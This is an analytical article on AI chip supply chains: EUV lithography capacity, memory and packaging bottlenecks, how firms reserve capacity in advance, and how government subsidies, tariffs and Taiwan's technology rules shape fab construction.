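The other two parts are the stages that carry the mask and the wafer. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers on the wafer must line up to within about 3 nm. The mask stage comes from Connecticut and the wafer stage from Europe.

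Suppliers also have to believe that demand will last. Patel argues that each firm in the chain orders a little less than its customer wants because it remembers earlier booms that ended badly. For example, ASML said in July that its immersion DUV shipments were low in the first half of 2026 because in 2025 it had asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer machines than customers turned out to want.

Still, ASML has expanded faster than Patel expected. The table compares his forecast with ASML's shipments and plans for standard (low-NA) EUV machines.

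| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, low-NA machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 expected |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 planned |
| 2028 | – | about 110 under study |
| 2030 | slightly over 100 | no figure announced |

By July, ASML (2026) had raised its plan for 2026 to around 65 machines, from at least 60 in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), with 30% more planned in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. ASML also expects to ship four or five high-NA machines, a newer type with a larger aperture, in 2026. If Patel included those, his figure of 70 was almost exactly right.

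He was less accurate about the pace of growth. He thought even a very aggressive expansion would take ASML only slightly past 100 machines a year by 2030, but ASML may reach that level in 2028, which would be two and a half times its 2025 output. According to the July call, it doesn't need new buildings because it is moving prototypes and research machines out of the enclosures where it assembles machines for customers, shortening assembly time, and pressing suppliers to get more out of equipment they bought in earlier years. A second expansion of this kind may be harder, because ASML can move its prototypes out only once.

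The wafer capacity of the machines ASML ships will grow faster than the number of machines. ASML's finance chief said the 30% increase in machines in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, because the company is dropping an older, slower model. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in fabs without taking up more floor space.

If ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stays at 110 a year, chipmakers will have 730–780 by the end of 2030, slightly more than Patel's 700. But on the schedule above, only machines delivered by mid-2028 can contribute to a cluster that opens in January 2030, and chipmakers would have about 455–505 of those. At Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could support 130–144 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

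### Is EUV really the limit?

Patel expects EUV to become the main limit on AI in 2028 or 2029, after several other shortages have eased. He says the limit in 2026 and 2027 is a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers put their tools.

ASML's latest results make his forecast more credible. In July its managers said planned output roughly matched demand. By October they expected output to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML was looking for ways to expand by more than the planned 30% in 2028. ASML has also agreed on new prices with its main customers and expects their full effect from 2028. Customers who fear a shortage sometimes order more than they need, so ASML's order book may exaggerate demand.

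Chipmakers also need DUV machines, which handle about 50 of the 70 lithography rounds on a 3 nm wafer, so a fab with plenty of EUV capacity could still run short of DUV capacity. ASML also plans to raise its immersion DUV capacity by 30% in 2027, from about 130 machines, and may do the same again in 2028.

#### Memory and packaging

Memory is the strongest other candidate for the bottleneck over the next two years. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three or four years. Patel says it took them another three to six months to start building after prices rose, and he expects no significant new fabs before late 2027 or 2028.

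Accelerator designers can't easily avoid the shortage by using ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Ordinary DRAM holds three to four times as much data per unit of wafer area, but the processor can access that data far more slowly. According to Patel, one stack of the latest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM connected along the same length of the chip's edge delivers 64–128 gigabytes a second.

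New memory fabs could end the memory shortage but bring the EUV shortage forward, because they also need EUV machines. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and when they finish their new buildings, they will compete with TSMC for the same machines. Switching to 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, would produce far more data capacity per EUV exposure, but memory makers don't expect it before the end of the decade.

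Advanced packaging was still in short supply in October, when Wei said that TSMC couldn't meet demand for CoWoS despite large increases in capacity every year. Patel considers packaging a much simpler process that firms can expand sooner. Packaging may well delay accelerators in a particular year, but it is less likely to be the limit in 2030.

#### Power

Patel thinks developers can get enough power if they pay more for it. Only three firms make the most efficient type of large gas turbine, but he tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired generators, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. Developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. They can afford higher electricity prices because electricity is a small share of their total cost. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100, an older Nvidia accelerator, from about $1.40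 to $1.50 an hour.

He also suggests that batteries and backup plants could cover the few hours of peak demand each year, which would free about 20% of the American grid, or roughly 200 GW. That is plenty at the current pace, but adding 200 GW of chips each year would require 240–260 GW of new electricity supply each time. Developers can free the spare grid capacity only once, so even with several hundred gigawatts of new generators, they could use up both sources in a few years.

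Labour could also be short. A 1.2 GW site in Texas employed about 5,000 people, and at that rate 200 GW would require more than 800,000. Patel expects builders to reduce this number by having factories in Asia assemble large sections in advance. His argument about power is persuasive up to 2028, but less so if the world can make 200 GW of chips a year.

#### Older nodes

Chipmakers could also try to do without EUV. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, proposed going back to 7 nm, which immersion DUV can print with multipatterning. He noted that Nvidia's much newer B100 does only about three times as many 16-bit calculations per second as the A100, a 7 nm chip. He argued that if the world has about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity, the old fabs might add another 50 or 100 GW.

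Dylan Patel replied that raw calculation speed is a poor guide to a chip's performance. Nvidia designed its newer chips for shorter number formats, so a test with 16-bit numbers underrates them. Large models also run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spread one across 160. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighbouring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. A denser process node puts more computing power on each chip, so less data has to cross the slow links. He said two generations of Nvidia chips, Hopper and Blackwell, can differ in performance by about 20 times when running the same model, though their calculation speeds differ by only two or three times.

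That last example proves less than Patel wants it to because, as he points out, Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. The gap between them comes from chip design and networking, and a designer could bring some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Huawei has already done something similar by joining two processors in one package. Patel accepts that some of the gains would carry over, and that 7 nm production might return if computing power became valuable enough. His stronger point is that TSMC can use the same packaging methods with 3 nm chips, so 7 nm chips would still be behind and use more electricity for the same work.

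TSMC is also converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and sharing work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to get more wafers out of them, according to NOWnews. This eases the clean-room shortage because TSMC doesn't have to wait for a new building. But every additional 3 nm wafer still needs about 20 EUV exposures.

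## How firms reserve chips, memory and packaging in advance

A chip designer that can't wait for a new fab has to compete for the output of existing ones. It usually starts by giving the chipmaker a forecast of how many wafers it will need over the next year or two. The designer can revise this forecast without penalty, so the chipmaker has little reason to install tools or turn away another buyer because of it.

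A non-cancellable order is a stronger commitment, because the customer must pay even if its own sales collapse. In return, the customer gets a place in the queue. The chipmaker can plan around the revenue, but it gives up the chance to sell the same wafers at a higher price later, and it may never get its money if the customer goes bankrupt.

A deposit or prepayment protects the supplier against bankruptcy and gives it cash for buildings and tools, but the customer bears the risk that the supplier finishes late or fails. *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July to prepay Amkor, a packaging company, to support more capacity in the United States. A second agreement in October brought Nvidia's deals with Amkor to nearly $3 billion and extended them to South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships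 to Boost AI Infrastructure Production*.

A long-term supply agreement sets volumes, and sometimes prices, for several years. It protects the customer in a shortage and the supplier in a glut. SK hynix has such agreements with 14 large customers for 2027 and 2028.

A customer can also invest in its supplier's factories. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the small wiring boards under packaged chips), would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus aims to have the extra capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also putting several billion dollars into packaging lines at SPIL, another Taiwanese firm (Trend, *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC*, 2026). Nvidia should have all its contracted capacity there by mid-2029, more than two and a half years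 after the announcement. That is about as long as it takes to build a fab, so large additions to packaging may be slower than Patel suggests.

### Paying to create a tool: ASML in 2012

Customers can fund a machine before anyone can build it in quantity. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and promised to fund its research over five years. ASML wanted the money to speed up EUV lithography and to develop machines for 450 mm wafers, which are larger than the standard 300 mm.

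| Customer | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

ASML returned the share money to its other shareholders, so only the research funding, about €1.4 billion, went directly to development. The three chipmakers had paid to make EUV more likely to exist, but they got almost no voting rights, and ASML remained free to sell the resulting machines to anyone. Intel, which paid the most, began volume production with EUV only in 2023, well after TSMC. The 450 mm project stalled within a couple of years, and chipmakers still use 300 mm wafers.

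An investment like this makes sense for a customer that would rather share a new tool with its rivals than go without it. To get ahead of them, the customer also has to reserve the output.

### Nvidia and Google at TSMC

Patel describes a contest of this kind over TSMC's 3 nm capacity for 2026. The account below is his, and he says he pieced it together from data on wafer orders and data-centre contracts.

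In 2025, Apple was using most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity but had begun moving to 2 nm, which would free much of the 3 nm capacity for other firms. Nvidia told TSMC early how much capacity it wanted and placed firm orders. Google and Amazon committed much later, partly because some of their own chips were behind schedule.

According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give capacity to ordinary server processors over accelerators, because sales of server processors grow more steadily. For example, it is keener to make Amazon's Graviton processors than Amazon's Trainium accelerators. TSMC also asked makers of circuit boards and memory whether customers could get the other parts they needed. Nvidia had already secured its memory, which made its wafer orders more credible. Reserving supply at one stage can therefore help a firm win capacity at another.

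Early in the third quarter of 2025, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks and had to explain the increase to TSMC. Many of these chips were for Anthropic, which had foreseen the demand before Google did. Then use of Google's own Gemini models surged, and its leaders asked TSMC for more. TSMC replied that it was sold out. It could perhaps find 5–10% more for 2026, but Google would have to wait until 2027 for the rest. Patel says Google now has to put Nvidia GPUs in some of its data centres because it can't get enough TPUs made.

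Patel's interviewer also quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. The estimate can't be checked against the two companies' accounts, because TSMC reports revenue by process node but not each customer's share of a node, and Nvidia reports its commitments to all suppliers as a single sum.

That sum does support Patel's broader claim that Nvidia committed early and heavily. In March 2026 he put its long-term contracts at $90 billion. That figure is plausible because it falls between the supply commitments Nvidia reported for October 2025, $50.3 billion according to a copy of its finance chief's commentary at Boardroom Alpha, and for the end of April 2026, $119 billion. The total has more than tripled since then. The table combines NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for July with the October figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's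 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal years end in January, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.

| Payments due in | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
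| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

These commitments are less rigid than Patel's mention of non-cancellable orders suggests. Nvidia says in its quarterly report that it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, although changes may cost it money.

Nvidia's purchase commitments still leave it little room for a bad year. If it meets its forecast for the current quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. It expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72–73%. The goods it sells that year would then cost it $200–208 billion, very close to what it has already committed to spend. The comparison is rough because some of what Nvidia buys will go into products for the following year. If sales came in a third below forecast, Nvidia could be left with nearly $70 billion of parts and capacity that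 it didn't need that year, less whatever it managed to postpone.

### Memory: letters of intent and contracts

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with the memory suppliers Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, its data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. The trade newspaper DIGITIMES reports that OpenAI wanted up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month and that both suppliers confirmed the figure. That could be as much as 40% of world output, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*.

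The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* points out that the letters didn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything or the suppliers to deliver anything. According to Capital Brief, OpenAI's statement called 900,000 wafers a target. Contrary Research describes the agreements as deals to buy uncut wafers, which OpenAI could choose to have made into HBM or ordinary memory. But it also quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said OpenAI was "seeking to order" the wafers.

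The figure of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month is also far too large for Stargate as OpenAI announced it. The project's budget of up to $500 billion by 2029 would buy about 10 GW at Patel's price of $50 billion per gigawatt. By his estimate of wafers per gigawatt, 10 GW of Rubin accelerators would use 1.7 million DRAM wafers, less than two months' supply at that rate. OpenAI probably meant the figure as a ceiling for a much larger expansion.

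Even so, memory buyers took the letters seriously. The Deep Dive reports that DRAM contract prices surged afterwards, and that Micron closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand, in December. The letters can't be the only cause, given the lack of new memory fabs and the demand for HBM. But a buyer who believes a rival may take 40% of supply has good reason to order early, even if the rival never signs a contract.

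Nvidia's memory agreements are firmer. In March 2026, Patel said Nvidia was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. By October it had signed multiyear agreements, and it gave these as the main reason its commitments had risen by $111 billion in three months.

Nvidia's advance contracts with suppliers don't seem to have protected it from rising prices. Manufacturing Dive quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, as saying that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further the next year. Nvidia was still honouring the prices it had agreed with customers who ordered early, so it absorbed the increase and expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72%. Its supplier contracts therefore probably fix quantities more firmly than prices.

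### When a deposit pays

A deposit works like an option. The buyer pays a small sum for the right to buy later at a known price, and loses only that sum if it decides not to buy. As an invented example, suppose a firm may need memory that costs $1 billion today. It can reserve the memory at that price with a $100 million deposit, which counts towards the total. If it waits and then needs the memory, it must pay $1.4 billion.

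If the firm reserves and demand arrives, it saves $400 million. If demand doesn't arrive, it loses the $100 million deposit. With p as the chance that demand arrives, reserving pays when

p × saving > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss ÷ (loss + saving)

Here the threshold is 100 ÷ 500, so the firm should reserve if it thinks the chance is above 20%. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is $550 million if it reserves and $700 million if it waits.

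Late buyers may also find too little memory left. Suppose the full order is worth $1.8 billion to the firm, but a late buyer can get only a quarter of it. The firm would make $800 million if it had reserved and $100 million if it had waited, so reserving is now worth $700 million when demand arrives. Google fared worse than this, if Patel is right that TSMC could offer it only 5–10% more.

A non-cancellable order changes the answer because the firm must take all the memory and resell what it can't use. The table shows the minimum p for each case.

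| Type of reservation | Loss if demand fails | Gain if demand arrives | Reserve if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit; late buyers can get everything | $100 million | $400 million | 20% |
| Deposit; late buyers can get a quarter | $100 million | $700 million | 12.5% |
| Non-cancellable; unwanted memory resells for $600 million | $400 million | $400 million | 50% |
| Non-cancellable; unwanted memory resells for $300 million | $700 million | $400 million | 64% |
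| Non-cancellable; resells for $600 million; late buyers can get a quarter | $400 million | $700 million | 36% |

The resale price matters most in a general slump. If the firm doesn't need its memory because buyers across the market overestimated AI demand, other firms will be selling too.

A reservation can also leave a firm paying more than the market price even when demand arrives. If the market price falls to $800 million, a firm with a deposit can abandon it and buy elsewhere for a total of $900 million, including the lost deposit, while a firm with a non-cancellable order must still pay $1 billion.

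H100 rental prices show how risky a long contract can be. Patel says an H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, and that by early 2026 some AI developers were paying up to $2.40. He says many people had expected newer chips to push the price down to about $1 by 2026. Someone who committed at $2 stood to save 40 cents an hour if the price rose to $2.40 and lose a dollar an hour if it fell to $1. By the same formula, signing made sense only if they thought the chance of a shortage was above 71%, so the decision was much less obvious at the time than it looks now.

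### Hoarding, exclusion and false demand

One complaint about early reservations is that a rich company can hoard capacity to keep it from rivals. Companies have some reason not to, because they have to pay for accelerators and memory that lose value as newer models arrive, but this doesn't restrain a company that signs only a letter of intent. Customers' money can also add capacity, as Nvidia's has at Amkor, Kinsus and SPIL. But until the new lines open, whatever one customer reserves is unavailable to the others, and Nvidia has first claim on much of what those lines will make.

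Small AI laboratories have a stronger complaint, since suppliers want customers who can pay for years. Patel says that for about four months providers refused to sign computing deals even with OpenAI because they thought it didn't have the money, and changed their minds after it raised more. Nvidia acknowledges in its quarterly report that companies with less capital can struggle to finance large projects, and that many AI developers can't secure long-term infrastructure contracts.

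Nvidia can make it easier for laboratories to get chips by buying in bulk and selling to many customers. It also backs some customers' credit. In August, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI campus in Ohio. In return, the campus will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. Small laboratories can also rent accelerators from cloud companies that Nvidia supplies. These arrangements give laboratories access to capacity but make them more dependent on the company that reserved it.

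Double ordering is harder to detect. In a shortage, customers may place the same order with several suppliers and cancel the extras once one delivers. Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001 after building up supplies to meet inflated orders. Two accelerator designers could also count the same data centre in their forecasts, because many sites, according to Patel, could take either company's chips. Non-refundable deposits discourage double ordering, and asking other suppliers helps TSMC spot orders that a customer couldn't use. Neither helps much if every customer makes the same honest mistake about demand.

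That kind of mistake produces the boom and bust the memory industry is known for. Contracts could make the cycle milder. Memory makers might have kept building fabs after their losses in 2023 if customers had promised to buy the output. But contracts also encourage suppliers to build for the same optimistic forecast. If AI revenue falls short, customers will try to postpone purchases just as the new fabs open, and a supplier may prefer to renegotiate rather than bankrupt its largest customer. Prepayments are safer for the supplier because it already has the money.

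### When a government stops the sale

A customer can sue a supplier that gives its promised wafers to someone else. But if a government forbids the export, the supplier generally can't deliver, and contracts often excuse it from paying damages. Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments would not entitle it to wafers that Taiwan's government barred from export.

Government action can also leave a buyer stuck with supplies it has already promised to take. In early 2025, the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 stock and purchase obligations, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Much of this was probably for parts that suppliers hadn't yet delivered, since Nvidia's accounts show about $3 billion of charges for excess purchase obligations that quarter.

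The United States later licensed small shipments of the H200, a more powerful accelerator, to particular Chinese customers, but NVIDIA reports that China's government then restricted the sales. The company took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for unwanted H200 stock and purchase obligations. It has since shipped only a fraction of what the licences allow, and those shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026.

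## How states build fabs before the demand arrives

A contract with TSMC would be worth little if a war closed Taiwan's ports. Governments that fear this can pay chipmakers to build fabs domestically, but they have to start years before anyone knows how many chips customers will want. That uncertainty also makes chipmakers hesitate, because a fab that opens in a slump may never earn back its cost. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25–35 billion.

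### What each instrument does to the decision

Suppose a fab costs $30 billion. It will be worth $45 billion to its owner if demand is strong and $10 billion if demand is weak, both invented figures. With p as the chance of strong demand, the firm should build when

p > (cost − value if weak) ÷ (value if strong − value if weak)

Without public help, the threshold is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. The table shows how much each instrument lowers it, again with invented amounts.

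| Instrument | Assumed effect | Build if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57% |
| Grant | pays $3 billion of the cost | 49% |
| Tax credit | pays 35% of the cost | 27% |
| Cheap loan | saves $1 billion in interest | 54% |
| Equity stake | government buys new shares at the market price | 57% |
| Tariff on imported chips | raises the fab's value by 10% in both cases | 49% |
| Purchase guarantee | raises the value in weak demand to $20 billion | 40% |

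The equity stake changes nothing here because the firm gives up shares worth as much as the cash it receives, though it does help a firm that can't raise money elsewhere. A purchase guarantee costs the government little if demand is strong but a lot in a slump. Governments rarely offer one for chips today, but American missile and space programmes had a similar effect in the early 1960s, when they bought nearly all the integrated circuits on the market.

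The US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 combined grants, loans and a tax credit. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and a credit worth 25% of what chipmakers spent on fabs and tools, for projects begun by the end of 2026. A 2025 law raised the credit to 35% and kept that deadline. TSMC's award was up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The tax credit is probably worth more to TSMC than the grants, since 35% of a single $30 billion fab is $10.5 billion if all the spending qualifies. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, which may have influenced the timing.

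The act also bars companies that take its grants from substantially increasing advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

In August 2025, the Trump administration converted most of Intel's public funding into shares, taking about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion that Intel was already due to receive from CHIPS grants and a defence programme. Intel got some of the cash sooner and no longer had to meet construction milestones to earn it. The government also got the right to buy another 5% at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry business. The deal therefore gave Intel less reason to build any particular fab on time and more reason to keep the fabs it had. Intel had already postponed its Ohio fabs to 2030 or later. A grant can lower the cost of a fab, but Intel's foundry mainly lacked customers.

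Local governments can also influence where companies build fabs. The Korea Times reports that TSMC has told Texas officials a property tax abatement would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab there.

### Tariffs with the largest buyers exempt

In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some AI chips under Section 232, which allows tariffs on national security grounds. The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges of computing speed and memory bandwidth, described in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to fall within either range.

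The tariff also exempts chips for large American AI data centres, startups, research and several other uses. But chips bound for China have to pass through the United States for testing, and The Korea Herald reports that they owe the tariff when they enter. The current tariff therefore looks more like a charge on sales to China than an incentive to build fabs in the United States.

The administration has threatened a broader second phase of tariffs that would reward investment. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that produce in the United States would be exempt and others should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Taiwan has already bargained on this basis. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes an agreement under which Taiwanese companies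 would invest $250 billion in the United States and Taiwan would guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, Taiwan gets tariff relief tied to new American capacity. Its chips would enter duty-free within a quota and face a tariff of at most 15% beyond it, but in late November Washington still hadn't published the broader rates, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

Ending the data-centre exemption would strengthen the tariff but raise costs for the companies building AI capacity. In *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, Stan (2026) cites an industry estimate that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and that companies would cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The estimate comes from a trade association for technology companies, which have an interest in a high number, but a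 tariff high enough to pay for fabs would still make data centres more expensive for years before the fabs open.

A tariff also has to last if it is to persuade chipmakers to build fabs. A fab begun because of a tariff in 2026 would sell most of its chips in the 2030s, under other presidents. The Supreme Court struck down some of Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, so a chipmaker has good reason not to count on a tariff lasting that long.

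### Arizona: from announcement to accelerator

TSMC's Phoenix campus is the best test of how quickly public policy can move advanced chipmaking.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces a $12 billion fab |
| 2021 | Construction begins |
| August 2022 | The CHIPS Act becomes law |
| November 2024 | The US government finalises TSMC's award |
| Late 2024 | The first fab begins volume production at 4 nm |
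| October 2025 | TSMC and Nvidia show the first Blackwell wafer made there |
| July 2026 | The fab makes processors for Nvidia's GB300, still packaged in Taiwan |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Planned volume production at 3 nm in the second fab |
| 2028 | Reported start of TSMC's own advanced packaging in Arizona |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years to go from announcement to volume production, and more than five to make a wafer of AI processors. If packaging starts on time, TSMC will be able to do both the chipmaking and the advanced packaging for an accelerator in Arizona about eight years after the announcement. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* dates the final CHIPS award to almost the same time as the first fab's production start. TSMC therefore decided to build that fab years before the award was final, though it made its plans expecting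 federal support.

TSMC has both delayed and sped up its Arizona fabs. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) planned to start the first in 2024 and the second, at 3 nm, in 2026. It postponed the first to 2025 because it lacked skilled workers, but then made up the lost time. It delayed the second to 2028, then moved it forward after American customers urged it to, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports. The second fab will still have taken nearly five years to build and equip. Some of that time was TSMC's choice, so it doesn't show how fast a fab can be built in Arizona.

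The third fab should be quicker, and although Arizona is still slower than Taiwan, the gap is shrinking. TSMC broke ground on the fab in spring 2025 (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025), and Chen (*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026) expects the tools to start arriving in September 2027. If installation takes as long as it has in the second fab, production could begin in mid-2028, a little over three years after the ground-breaking. In Taiwan, TSMC planned to begin work on a 1.4 nm fab in November 2025 and aims for volume production in 2028 (AnySilicon, *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5*, 2025).

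TSMC's promised investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion, for ten fabs and two packaging plants. Much of this plan has no dates. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the fifth fab, for example, has no public production date.

#### How much, and at what cost

Lutnick said at the December ceremony that less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips America uses had been made in the country, and that the share would rise to 40% and then 50%, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. TSMC's plans make 50% look far off. In 2025 the company said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond would eventually be in Arizona. In October 2026 it had nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development, and Observer reports that 13 of them were in Taiwan.

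Chip quality seems to be less of a problem than critics expected. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* says the first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The city is promoting the project, but Apple, AMD and Nvidia buy chips from the fab.

Costs are higher at TSMC's fabs in Arizona and elsewhere overseas than in Taiwan. TSMC estimates that its overseas fabs together will reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and perhaps by three or four in later years, according to NOWnews. The margin gap between these fabs and Taiwan's must be larger, because the overseas fabs bring in only a small part of TSMC's revenue. If they brought in 10%, for example, a two-point loss overall would mean their margin was about 20 points below Taiwan's.

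AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. That premium matters less for AI than for cheap electronics. At roughly $20,000 a wafer, a common industry estimate for 3 nm, the 55,000 wafers in Patel's gigawatt of Rubin accelerators would cost $1.1 billion. A 20% premium would add $220 million, less than half a percent of the data centre's $50 billion cost.

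#### The trip back to Taiwan

Accelerators made from Arizona wafers still depend on Taiwan. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Arizona-made processors are flown to Taiwan for packaging, and in December Mint reported that TSMC did all its advanced packaging in Asia. The flight takes only a day or so, but if ships and planes couldn't reach Taiwan, the processors would pile up in Phoenix until another company could package them.

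Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) says TSMC's two Arizona packaging plants should open by 2028. In June 2026, TSMC signed a ten-year agreement to buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor, which is building its own campus in Arizona. Intel can also do advanced packaging in the United States, but it would be a poor emergency substitute because chip designers have to adapt their products to Intel's method.

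### What a home fab still has to import

A fab in Phoenix uses the same Dutch, German and Japanese equipment as one in Taiwan, and it also needs imported chemicals, gases and minerals. The US government accepts this dependence in its tariff policy. In November 2026, it proposed new tariffs on goods from 14 economies but exempted most chipmaking equipment, including the ASML machines TSMC imports, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

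TSMC's Arizona fabs also depend on people and know-how from Taiwan. In 2024, about half of the company's roughly 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. It now employs more than 3,500 people there, but still develops its new processes mainly in Taiwan. An Arizona fab cut off from the engineers in Taiwan could probably keep making its existing chips, but it would have more trouble fixing problems and would struggle to move to the next node.

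Accelerators also need memory, and most DRAM fabs are in Asia. If the second Arizona fab made 20,000 wafers a month, all for Rubin, Patel's figures imply enough processors for about 4.4 GW of accelerators a year. Those accelerators would need about 740,000 wafers of DRAM. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) reports that SK hynix broke ground in August on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana costing more than $4 billion. But that plant will need finished DRAM from elsewhere.

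The host country does gain control over the machines already installed. The Dutch government can refuse to let ASML sell another machine, but it can't take back one that is already running in Phoenix. A blockade of Taiwan wouldn't stop that machine either, and in an emergency American law could put military or other priority customers first in the queue. The fab's output is secure for as long as its spare parts and materials last, but its expansion still depends on the suppliers.

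### Rapidus and Taiwan's technology rules

A government that subsidises a foreign firm's fab gets a factory but little of the firm's knowledge. Japan is funding both foreign and domestic chipmakers. It has subsidised TSMC's fabs in Kumamoto. The first took less than three years to build, and TSMC now plans to make 3 nm chips in the second in 2028. Japan is also funding Rapidus, a new company in Hokkaido that aims to make 2 nm chips.

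Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion, more than 200 times as much. Rapidus licensed its process from IBM, bought EUV machines from ASML and made its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. As of early 2026, it aimed to start volume production in the fiscal year ending March 2028.

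A prototype proves little about yield, which TSMC improves by processing huge numbers of wafers for demanding customers. Rapidus has never done this and needs large orders before it can learn much. In the model above, grants reduce its costs but don't raise the low chance of strong demand for an unproven foundry. A purchase guarantee might help more. If Rapidus succeeds, though, Japan will have a domestic owner able to decide where to build the next fab, which Arizona's subsidies can't provide.

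Taiwan limits technology transfer to keep that power. Its government reviews TSMC's large overseas investments, and in late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which overseas fabs must stay two generations behind the newest process at home. How advanced those fabs can be depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start 1.4 nm production in Taiwan in 2028. If the recent generations are 3, 2 and 1.4 nm, Arizona would then be limited to 3 nm. If TSMC's 1.6 nm process also counts, the third Arizona fab could make 2 nm chips.

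Reports also differ on which processes TSMC will use in Arizona. TrendForce relays an expectation that Arizona would focus on 2 nm to 1.6 nm while 1.4 nm production stayed centred in Taiwan. GeekRadar reported more recently that TSMC plans to use its 1.4 nm process at the new part of the Phoenix campus, but gave no date. Both could be right if Arizona gets the process several years after Taiwan.

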